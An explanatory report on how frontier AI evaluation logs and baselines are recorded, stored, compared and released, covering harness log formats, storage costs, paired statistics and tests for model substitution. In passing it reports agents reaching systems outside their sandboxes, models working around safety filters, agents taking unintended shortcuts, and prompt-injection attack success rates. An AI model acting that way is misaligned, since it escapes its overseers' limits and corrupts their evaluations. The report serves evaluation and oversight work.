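# Keeping and releasing evaluation logs and baselines for frontier AI systems

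## What evaluation logs and baselines are

An evaluation log is the record of a test of an AI system. It contains the instructions the system received, the settings, every step it took, its final answer and the grade. A baseline is a result that evaluators compare the new one with, such as the previous model's score or that of human professionals on the same tasks. Companies that build frontier AI models produce many logs and baselines before each release, but they publish a summary and keep most of the rest internal. Whether companies keep or release these records has mattered more since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached real computer systems outside their test environments.

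A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any current model can do. The term has no precise cutoff. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that it picks systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. One rough guide is the computing power used to train a model, though the institute acknowledges that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

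### The tests and the testers

Much pre-release testing concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning the harm a model could do if misused or left to act on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with dangerous capabilities may still behave well, so developers also test alignment, which is whether the model does what its developer and users intend, or instead lies, cheats on its tasks, or tries to escape the closed environment it runs in.

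Testers also attack the safeguards, which include the refusals that developers train into a model and the filters they put around it. In a typical result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan planted hostile instructions in material that the model would read while coding. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, or 2.05% with an added layer of detection. A stronger version of the same attacker succeeded 56.87% of the time without that layer, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which attacker produced it.

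Developers evaluate a model more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations at three stages (research, use by its own staff, and release), with a safety review before a model moves on to the next. Developers therefore test a series of checkpoints, which are versions of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at particular moments in training. Anthropic, which calls them snapshots, generally evaluates several and considers both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it in its final judgement of risk.

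Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations in that card, and Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much testing across the industry stays in-house. Contractors do some of the rest. The consultancy Deloitte, for example, helped Anthropic develop two virology tasks. Non-profit groups such as METR, which studies how much AI systems can do on their own, test models by arrangement with the developers. Britain and the United States have government institutes for testing models, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI argues that outside testers are more independent, including in choosing which risks to examine, and that a government body can draw on national-security information. It also thinks the science is too young for an outside test to certify that a system is safe.

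### One run, from task to grade

The records are easiest to understand through a single case. The one below is invented, but its set-up follows a real evaluation that *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses as its example. The task is a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard form in computer security. A secret string of text, the flag, is somewhere on a target computer, and whoever submits it solves the task.

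Suppose the target is the server of a fictional web shop, and the model is a checkpoint from a month before release. A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, testers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools (here a command line and a Python interpreter), standing instructions and a loop. On each pass through the loop, the model writes something, the scaffold executes any command in it, and the output goes back to the model. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. A harness is the software that sets up tasks, runs the model on them, records what happens and grades the result. Here it starts two isolated virtual machines, one for the agent and one for the shop, and loads the instructions.

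The model begins with a few sentences of reasoning, its chain of thought, in which it decides to first find out which services the server runs. It calls a scanning program and gets an error because the program isn't installed. It writes a short Python script that does the same job, finds the shop's login page and spends eighteen steps failing to get past it. In step 23 it lists a neighbouring directory and finds the flag in a backup archive that the task's author forgot to delete. The model remarks in its chain of thought that this is probably not the intended way in, but submits the flag anyway. The grader checks that the submitted string matches the expected one and records a pass, fourteen minutes after the run began.

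That one attempt is called a run. The transcript is the step-by-step record of the run, including the messages, the commands and their results. The evaluation log contains the transcript, the settings, the instructions and the grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a trial and a scaffold an agent harness. It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. It says the log should also include the grader's instructions and decision, because graders make mistakes too.

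Software does much of the record-keeping automatically. AISI's *eval logs*, a manual page for its open-source harness Inspect, explains that the program saves log files to a folder by default. AISI's *Log Viewer* describes a tool for opening a single run and reading its messages, scoring and metadata.

One run proves little, because the same model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 tasks in their test ten times and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per run. Suppose the invented model gets the flag in seven runs out of ten. Whether that should worry anyone depends on the baseline. The result matters if the previous model managed two and a professional needs an hour for the task. It matters much less if a free model that anybody can download also gets seven. AISI compares all its test results with a baseline,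 either humans (experts or novices, depending on the threat) or other leading models. Anthropic's card compares Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, with experts on a set of virology questions, some of them with images. The experts averaged 0.221, and the model scored 0.58.

Still, the seven passes may not all be break-ins, because the grade is the same whether the agent got through the login page or found the flag in a forgotten archive. Kirgis and colleagues collected real cases of this sort, including cybersecurity agents that found the answers in online blogs and coding agents that looked up the later state of a project in its version history. Scores can also be too low. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, the model did unexpectedly badly, and the transcripts contained several runs in which the agent had declined key steps, often saying they were too dangerous.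 A search for words such as "sorry" caught only some of these refusals, so someone had to read the transcripts.

### What reaches the system card

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the tests, the safeguards and the reasoning behind the release. These documents have grown long. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google issued a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for that model. Thezvi welcomed the length but complained of scores that readers had no way to interpret.

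In a card, the invented run would make up only one four-hundredth of a single figure, perhaps shown beside the previous model's figure. Readers would learn about the backup archive only if someone had read the transcript, seen that the archive mattered and chosen to mention it.

Real cards involve the same reduction on a larger scale. For the alignment chapter of its September 2026 card, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts read hundreds, other models helped review them, and the card prints a few. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from an earlier Anthropic card about a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a version without safeguards, and Anthropic had another model grade them for refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. The card reports the finding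 but not the 1,000 transcripts, so readers can't check it for themselves.

Mistakes can also carry over into the published percentages. Gray Swan discovered that, because a default setting had changed, models had used extended reasoning in some runs that previous Anthropic cards labeled "without thinking". Readers could not have detected this error from the percentages.

To check its own selection of what to report, Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked it to compare the two. The review was favourable on accuracy, with reservations about what the draft left out. Staff had grouped one incident, in which a model read files outside its sandbox (its closed test environment), with two other observations that the card reports only in aggregate. Anthropic answered that it needed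 third parties' approval to describe those two, and that it considered neither as concerning as the one it reported. To its credit, Anthropic printed the criticism, but the reviewer was its own product and the evidence was its internal correspondence, so no outsider can repeat the exercise.

### Retaining, sharing and releasing

Retaining a record means keeping it, sharing it means showing it to chosen outsiders under conditions (for example, to METR under a confidentiality agreement), and releasing it means publishing it for anyone. A developer can stop at retaining or sharing, and a demand for "the logs" may mean any of the three. Kirgis and colleagues want the release of logs to become the default expectation when a new model appears, but with gated access for independent evaluators and with redaction, the removal or paraphrasing of sensitive parts. By the definitions above, most of that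 is sharing. Deletion and release are both irreversible, since a developer cannot recover a deleted transcript or recall a published one from the internet.

People return to old logs after an incident to find out what an agent did and whether earlier models had done it too. For example, after a testing partner caught Fable 5's successor reading files outside its sandbox, it turned out that Fable 5 had done the same. When somebody claims to have been harmed, a court or regulator may also ask what the developer had seen in its tests, and when.

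The remaining purpose is to check claims about what a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed transcripts from the airline part of τ-Bench, a test in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. The usual measure is the share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five. Across 13 agents, it averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the flawed tasks. Much of the agents' apparent weakness was due to faults in the test, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

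### How evaluation logs differ from customers' logs

Evaluation logs and records of customer conversations, which AI companies also hold, are sensitive for different reasons. The obvious concern with customer records is privacy. Evaluation logs involve few private individuals, since the people who appear in them are mostly testers and hired experts, so the usual argument for deleting records quickly is weak.

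An evaluation log often documents a model that no customer has used or ever will use. That makes the log a commercial secret, so AISI gives each main AI company and each pre-release exercise a code name and restricts access to people on named lists.

Many runs use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers prepare without the usual safeguards because refusals would reveal little about what the model can do. AISI says outside evaluators need access to such a version. Anthropic generally used one when it asked specialists to work out catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios with the model and rate their feasibility. The transcripts of those sessions probably contain help that the released product blocks, which is a reason to guard them even if releasing them would not harm the company commercially.

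The tests also need protection. A transcript reveals the task and often the solution. Once public, it may end up in the training data of a later model, whose score on that task then reflects memory as well as skill, a problem evaluators call contamination.

Evaluation logs can overlap with records of ordinary use, because developers let their own staff work with models before release. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which a model has tools. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. These records contain real work, including code and interactions with colleagues, but the model is not available to the public.

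To keep its test content secret, AISI wants outside evaluators to have protections such as non-logging guarantees, in which a developer promises not to record what the testers send to its model. If a developer makes and keeps that promise, the evaluator has the only full log of the test.

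## What a complete log records, and what gets lost

When an evaluator holds the only full log of a test, anything that log omits is permanently lost. How much it omits depends mainly on the harness, the software that records the test. Inspect, AISI's open-source harness, is a good example because AISI documents every field of its log format and other groups' software can read the files. Transluce, a research lab, explains in its help page *Inspect* how to load them into Docent, its program for exploring transcripts.

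The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* divides a log's fields between a header, which holds the settings and overall scores, and a separate record for each run. The invented web-shop exercise from the previous section, in which an agent found the flag in a forgotten backup archive, shows what these fields are for.

### From the task to the verdict

The log stores the task's text, the expected answer, the task's version and the commit that identifies the exact state of its code in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. If the task's author deletes the backup archive and the next model gets the flag in four runs out of ten, where the old one got it in seven, nobody can tell without the version whether the new model is weaker or the task is harder. A field called "dirty" records whether the code had uncommitted changes. If it did, the commit alone does not identify what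 ran.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task, matters most after an incident. If the agent scans a machine other than the shop's server, investigators will want to know whether its instructions forbade that. Inspect keeps the instructions it sends among the run's messages. But the test, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that this can make it hard to establish exactly what the agent saw.

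Inspect records the scaffold's settings, the available tools, the limits on messages, tokens, time and cost, and which limit, if any, stopped the run. A reader can then tell whether the agent failed to find the flag or reached a limit while still looking. Staff can change some settings during a run, and Inspect logs who made each change and when.

The log records the model's name and its sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The name is plain text, so it identifies a checkpoint only if the developer gave every checkpoint a unique name. Inspect also records fallbacks, where a different model answered in place of the one the tester requested. If a system card attributes a refusal to the new model, this field shows whether another model was answering during that run.

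The main part of the log is a sequence of events. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event*, each model call is recorded with its input, available tools and output, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Both have start and finish times. If the owner of an outside server reports an intrusion at 14:07, investigators need those times to match the agent's commands with the server's own records.

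The state of the test environment is harder to capture. Inspect logs the type of sandbox, the files copied into it, the set-up script and the commands that run inside. It cuts the recorded input and output of a sandbox command to 100 lines, so if the agent prints a customer list of 3,000 lines, most of the list is missing from that event. The tool call's own record may hold more of it. Another field stores the harness's variables at the end of the run, but not a copy of the server's disk. So the log may not show whether the agent left a new user account on the shop's server.

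Token counts show how many tokens a model needed to pass. Finding the flag with 50,000 tokens is a different result from finding it with two million, and no one can tell whether the older model would have succeeded on the same budget without knowing what that budget was. Error records show whether a run failed because of the model or because of a lost connection.

The last things a complete log records are the submission and the grading. The log should show whether a failed run submitted the wrong flag, or the right one with a stray space that the grader did not accept. Scores can also change later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, a guide to Inspect's log format, gives the example of a researcher who corrects a score after finding a bug in a model that acts as grader. Inspect keeps the original score in a history, along with the editor's name and reason, so a later reader can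 check whether a run now marked as a pass was first marked as a fail.

A tester can check whether the recorded settings are complete by using them to repeat the evaluation, provided the developer still offers the same model. Inspect has a command that turns a log back into a configuration file for the repeat run.

### A common format for results

Most published results include far less than this. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a shared format and have started a public database that uses it. They give the example of LLaMA 65B, an older open model with reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses.

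The format has five blocks. The source block records who ran the evaluation and whether they were the model's developer or an independent party. The model block identifies the model and how the evaluator accessed it, because the same weights can give different results on different services. The third block records the generation settings. The results block defines each score, including whether higher is better, because 0.31 is a good result on a measure of toxic output but a poor one on a coding test. The last block is optional and records the outcome for each item, with prompts, answers and, for agents, tool calls.

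Software converts logs from Inspect and from two other widely used harnesses, HELM and lm-eval-harness, into this format. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 aggregate results. The contributors accept incomplete records because requiring complete ones would have excluded most existing results. They mark missing settings as missing instead of filling in defaults, so the database also shows what evaluators leave out. On average across its 31 source formats, 23% of records give the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model. When all records are pooled, only 2% name the platform.

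Item-level results are the most useful part of a log. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM tests and compared the scores item by item with HELM's official ones. On one test, the official answers from the open model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text. On another, the order of rows in the source data had changed, so the same procedure picked entirely different questions. Average scores would have hidden the cause of both problems.

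The format's designers acknowledge that it has limits. It only partly covers tests with several agents, and it depends on laboratories and leaderboards choosing to fill it in. A record can also show a discrepancy without explaining it if nobody wrote down how the model was served. The format is also weak for incident work, because investigators need transcripts, but these belong to the optional block, so a contributor can submit a valid record without them.

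### The usual gaps

Even a carefully built harness can record only what passes through it. Logs often have gaps, as did OpenAI's transcripts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some of the agent's reasoning may never reach the log. A provider can redact the chain of thought or return only a summary, and the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai* has settings for requesting a concise summary, a detailed one or none. In the web-shop run, a summary might omit the model's remark about the backup archive, which is the best evidence that the agent knew it was taking a shortcut. The provider may still have the full text, which would make the developer's log more complete than an outside evaluator's.

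Agents increasingly delegate work to sub-agents, and the harness may log each one separately. In *Transect*, which presents a tool for reading long transcripts, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a run spread over 131 separately logged sessions. To connect the sessions, they wrote a program that matched each file written in one session with later reads of it in another. It found 922 such reads, but the purpose of 558 remained unclear. They suggest that harnesses should also record file versions and what each sub-agent hands back. It also helps if every entry links to the entry that started it. Inspect has a field for this link for stretches of activity, and an event format from NVIDIA has one for every event.

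Timestamps are also often lost. Without them, a transcript still shows the order of one agent's actions, but that isn't enough when there are several agents. Pilditch and colleagues warn that positions in their merged sequence do not establish how much time passed, which of two agents acted first, or whether they acted at the same moment. Anyone investigating an apparently coordinated attack by agents would need to ask about these things early on.

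Failed runs are the easiest records to lose, because nobody wants them at the time. Inspect writes a log even when an evaluation crashes, and when a tester retries the evaluation, the new attempt goes into a new file that reuses the runs already completed. The new file looks complete, so a tester might delete the old one and lose the record of the failures. Inspect can also retry a single run automatically, in which case it keeps the error message and the events since the last call to the model, but not what the agent did earlier in that attempt. If an agent left its sandbox at step 10 and hit a network error at step 40, the log could therefore omit the sandbox escape. Software faults can also hide records. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for a bug that made the program read truncated logs as empty.

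When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the recorder saves only the final conversation, the original text is lost. If it saves every message but not the compaction, a reader may assume that the agent still had an instruction in its context when the scaffold had dropped it 200 steps earlier. The log has to record what the model received at each call so that a reader can tell whether an agent that left the sandbox ignored the rule against it or no longer had that rule in its context.

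The environment usually disappears as well. Testers reset or delete the virtual machines after a run so that the next one starts clean, which erases any changes the agent made without printing them to the screen.

### What it costs to save everything

A recorder can close the compaction gap by saving the model's full input at every call, but a naive way of doing so takes up a great deal of space. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole conversation again each time. Take a run of 500 steps in which each step adds 1,000 tokens, at about 4 bytes a token, and ignore compaction. The final transcript takes up

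500 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 MB.

The input is 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 500,000 at the last. Saving all of these inputs takes

(1 + 2 + … + 500) × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 125,250 × 4,000 bytes, or about 500 MB.

The full record is 250 times the size of the transcript, and almost all of it is repetition. The ratio grows as runs get longer. With 1,000 steps, the transcript doubles to 4 MB, while the full record roughly quadruples to 2 GB. At the original run length, an evaluation of 40 tasks with ten attempts at each, like the one in the previous section, would need 0.8 GB for the transcripts or 200 GB for the full records.

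The remedy is to store each distinct message once, in a pool, and give it a number. The record of each model call then lists numbers instead of text. To show what the model received at step 300, a program looks up that step's numbers in order, so no text is lost. Even if every call lists each earlier message separately, the 125,250 entries add only about 1 MB at 8 bytes a number.

Inspect has worked this way since version 0.3.206. The UK AI Security Institute reports that this change and a better compression method together made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, and reduced them much more on longer tasks. A log can still be several gigabytes.

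Cost explains some of Inspect's other defaults. Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error, unless testers choose to keep the rest. Testers can also turn off image storage, but they can't recover the missing images later. If an agent works from screenshots, the log will then be missing what the agent was looking at.

Storing repeated text once saves much less space in snapshots of the agent's environment. A snapshot of a virtual machine contains an operating system, installed programs and data, most of which the agent never touches. If the web shop's server has a modest 5 GB disk, a single snapshot is 2,500 times the size of the 2 MB transcript, and taking one after each of 500 steps produces 2.5 TB. Saving only the parts of the disk that changed cuts this sharply, but recording running programs and open network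 connections also requires a copy of the machine's memory.

An evaluator can save storage by keeping only the original machine image, the set-up script and the list of commands, then rerunning the commands to rebuild the final state. This works for a closed test such as the web shop, if its programs behave the same way each time. It doesn't work once an agent has reached a real system on the internet, because the evaluator has no image of that system. A reasonable compromise is to save one snapshot at the end of each run that reviewers flag, before the harness deletes the machine.

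### Keeping a very long transcript readable

A complete log is of little use if nobody can get through it. Transect, an open-source program that AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs, is meant to help a person navigate the log of one long run. It numbers the model's outputs, which it calls turns, and then applies two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract facts already in the log, such as token use, messages from human operators, compactions and sub-agent launches. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing at each point, from a list of activities that the user wrote beforehand. The report shows the results on a single timeline, and a reviewer can go from any label to the turns behind it.

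Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up as a conference paper. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to sub-agents. It included 79 sub-agent launches, 57 messages from a human operator and eight compactions. The timeline showed a long opening stretch spent on permissions and tools, then building and running tests, and finally a great deal of drafting and reviewing. Writing and self-review took roughly three quarters of the tokens that Transect counted as new work. Coming up with solutions took about 22,000 of 14.5 million tokens. The scanner labelled two of the main agent's 580 turns as forming a hypothesis.

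Hardly anyone would have found this striking result about an AI researcher by reading the transcript from start to finish. But the result depends on the labels, and each turn received only one main label, so ideas that came up in passing while the agent was debugging or reflecting may not have been counted. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

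The labels came from Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research. It judged every turn five times and gave the same answer all five times for 81.7% of them. That is fairly consistent, but the labels could still be wrong, and nobody compared them with those of human experts. The demonstration also didn't measure whether reviewers work faster or catch more with the report than without it. It covers a single run, so it can't show how Opus 4.7 generally behaves or whether the operator's messages caused the changes of activity that followed them.

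Transect also cannot show anything missing from the log it reads. If the harness did not record a tool failure, the timeline has no mark for it, and a reviewer may assume that nothing went wrong. Unless the user specifies which attempts to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one. On the web-shop exercise, it would show only one of the seven runs that found the flag, and a reviewer would have to request the three that did not.

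## Baselines and how later results are compared with them

Evaluators can continue comparing new results with a baseline only if someone kept enough of it. How much is enough depends on the kind of baseline.

### Kinds of baseline

The most familiar baseline is an earlier model. If the tests haven't changed, evaluators can reuse that model's old results, provided they kept the outcome of every run, the task versions, the scaffold and the token budget. If the tests have changed, they need the old model itself so they can run it on the new tasks.

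Human performance is harder to reuse as a baseline, because people differ from one another much more than copies of a model do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Claude Mythos 5.1's lead over the experts on Anthropic's virology questions, for example, would mean much less if the experts had worked without reference material or answered questions outside their specialty. Under the standard, a developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference, such as an earlier model's scores or expert judgement.

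The standard covers what to report, but an archive also needs each person's answer to each question and, in a timed test, how long each answer took. Evaluators need these records if they later find a faulty question and want to drop it.

Comparing a model with experts doesn't show how much the model would help non-experts. To measure that, researchers can randomly assign volunteers to a group that has the model or a control group that works without AI help. The control group's results are the baseline. Researchers need to keep every participant's score, group and permitted tools. They also need to record who dropped out, because the comparison will be biased if weaker participants leave one group more often than the other. Volunteers searching the web in 2027 will probably find better material than volunteers did in 2024, so a new study usually needs a new control group.

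The baseline for measuring the safeguards' effect is the same model without them. Suppose the released version of the web-shop agent finds the flag in two runs out of ten and the helpful-only version finds it in seven. The safeguards probably explain the gap, and an attacker who gets around them can expect a success rate closer to seven in ten. To repeat this comparison, an evaluator needs both sets of weights and the exact version of every filter, because a developer can change the filters without changing the model.

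An evaluator can also save a sample of the tested model's ordinary outputs, with the prompts and settings that produced them. Nobody grades these outputs. They let someone check after release whether the public is getting the model that the evaluators tested.

### Why average scores are not enough

On a test of 200 tasks with one run per task, an old model might solve 90 (45%) and a new one 106 (53%). The new model may be better at this kind of task, or the difference may be due to chance.

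Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The standard error of the gap then measures how much it would typically vary from one such sample to another. If the evaluator has only the two averages, p₁ and p₂, and the number of tasks, n, the formula is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]
= √[0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.53 × 0.47/200] ≈ 0.050, or 5 points.

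The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −2 to +18 points. Since the interval includes zero, a developer could truthfully say that the test found no significant change.

Now suppose the developer kept item-level results. Both models solved 82 tasks and both failed 86. The new model solved 24 that the old one had failed, and failed 8 that the old one had solved. Give each task a difference d, which is +1 if only the new model solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is 16/200 = 0.08, the same 8 points as before, but the standard error is now

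SE = √[Var(d)/n]
= √[((24 + 8)/200 − 0.08²)/200] ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The interval is about 2.6 to 13.4 points, which excludes zero, so the same runs now show a statistically significant improvement. (Miller divides by n − 1 when calculating the variance, which makes no visible difference with 200 tasks.) The paired formula is more precise because it cancels out the variation between tasks that are easy for both models and tasks that are hard for both, which the first formula counts as noise in the gap.

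Pairing does not always help this much. If the new model had solved 58 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 42 that the old one solved, the totals would still be 90 and 106, but the paired standard error would be 5 points. A reader who has only the averages cannot tell which case applies. Transcripts of the newly failed tasks are also worth reading, because they may show that the new model has started refusing tasks or that a tool has stopped working.

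*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison in general, since it improves precision and requires nothing extra. A developer unwilling to publish item-level results could follow Miller's suggestion and report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores, which is about 0.69 in the example. Those figures are enough only for the pair of models the developer chose to compare. A table of task numbers and outcomes would let anyone with access to the tasks make the same comparison for a later model, without revealing anything about the tasks' content.

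The records also need to show which attempts were at the same task. If each model attempted each task ten times, the analysis should use the success rate on each task, because ten attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at ten different tasks. Related tasks cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it. An evaluator can make this correction only if the log also records which tasks belong together.

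### Checking that the deployed model is the one evaluators tested

A system card reports tests of particular checkpoints, but customers get whatever the company currently serves under the model's name. Since the tests, the company may have trained the model further, compressed it to save money or given it different standing instructions. Outsiders usually can't inspect the weights, but they can compare the deployed model's outputs with a stored sample of the tested checkpoints' outputs.

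The same model gives different answers to the same prompt, so a single mismatch doesn't show that the model has changed, and the test has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts with an average of ten completions per prompt, and compared completions token by token. Their test flags a model if its completions differ from the reference completions by more than completions within each collection differ from one another, with a threshold that allows for chance and sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test's median power (the probability of catching a real change) was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) offering four of Meta's open Llama models, and flagged 11, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

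Gao and colleagues compared these endpoints with Meta's released weights, but the reference can also be earlier output from the same service, so the method can work for closed models. A sample of 250 completions at 50 tokens each comes to 12,500 tokens, or 0.5% of the limit for a single run in Dubois and colleagues' cybersecurity test. An outside evaluator could easily collect this sample before its pre-release access ends.

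Even shorter answers can identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models to respond to ten small tasks in four languages with a single token, and used the distribution of each model's answers as its fingerprint. With the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. They rose to 10.6% with only about 120 queries.

Token probabilities carry more information than the tokens alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and requested one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process requests in batches, so they averaged the results of repeated requests. They then randomly shuffled the baseline and later results together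 many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only one step of extra training. It scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao's test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of altered from unaltered models.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody can calculate an error rate for these, because only the providers know what happened. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The method also needs a provider that returns probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne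 and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which two next tokens are tied as the likeliest, so that a small change in the model shows up in the output tokens.

Substitution is harder to detect when the provider replaces the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies studied this case in *API-TAIL* (2026). Their test measures how surprising each response is under the claimed model, adjusts for the provider's temperature setting, and counts the responses that are still unusually surprising. Across 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by another model, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Their adaptation of Gao's test had no power with the same number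 of requests and share of substitutions.

The results were worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. API-TAIL detected it 33% of the time in one set-up with short answers, and at most 7% of the time in another with long ones. This is a serious weakness for checking frontier models, because a model that a developer changes after testing will usually still be similar to the original. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it trusts with them could run it.

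A flag from any of these tests justifies asking the developer what changed, but it doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A pass is limited evidence too, because two models can give similar answers to ordinary prompts and still behave differently on rare, dangerous ones.

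An evaluator saving a sample for this purpose should take it from the release candidate with its normal safeguards, because a sample from the helpful-only version would differ from the public model anyway. It is safest to use the default settings. For example, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page reports that the October 2026 version of its programming interface removed the temperature setting, so outsiders using that version can't match a sample taken at an unusual temperature. The evaluator should also keep the prompts private, because a provider could recognise monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those, as Chauvin and colleagues point out.

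### When the tasks or the method change

A baseline can also change while the model stays the same. METR's time-horizon measurements are a good example because METR has published the figures from before and after its changes.

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) corrects the misreading that such a model can work alone for two hours.

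METR gives each task a length t, based on how long people took or on a researcher's estimate. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

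In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. The estimates for the same models changed as follows.

| Model | Original estimate (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
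|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the older GPT-4 on the original suite and 91 times on the new one. Combining GPT-4's figure from the old list with Opus 4.5's from the new one gives a ratio of 59, which is wrong for both suites. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Most of the new horizon estimates were still within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

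METR could have used its stored results to account for the 15 discarded tasks and for 13 revised tasks where only the human time had changed. But the 73 new tasks and the 40 with new definitions required fresh runs of the old models, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR had run o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks before those two models were deprecated.

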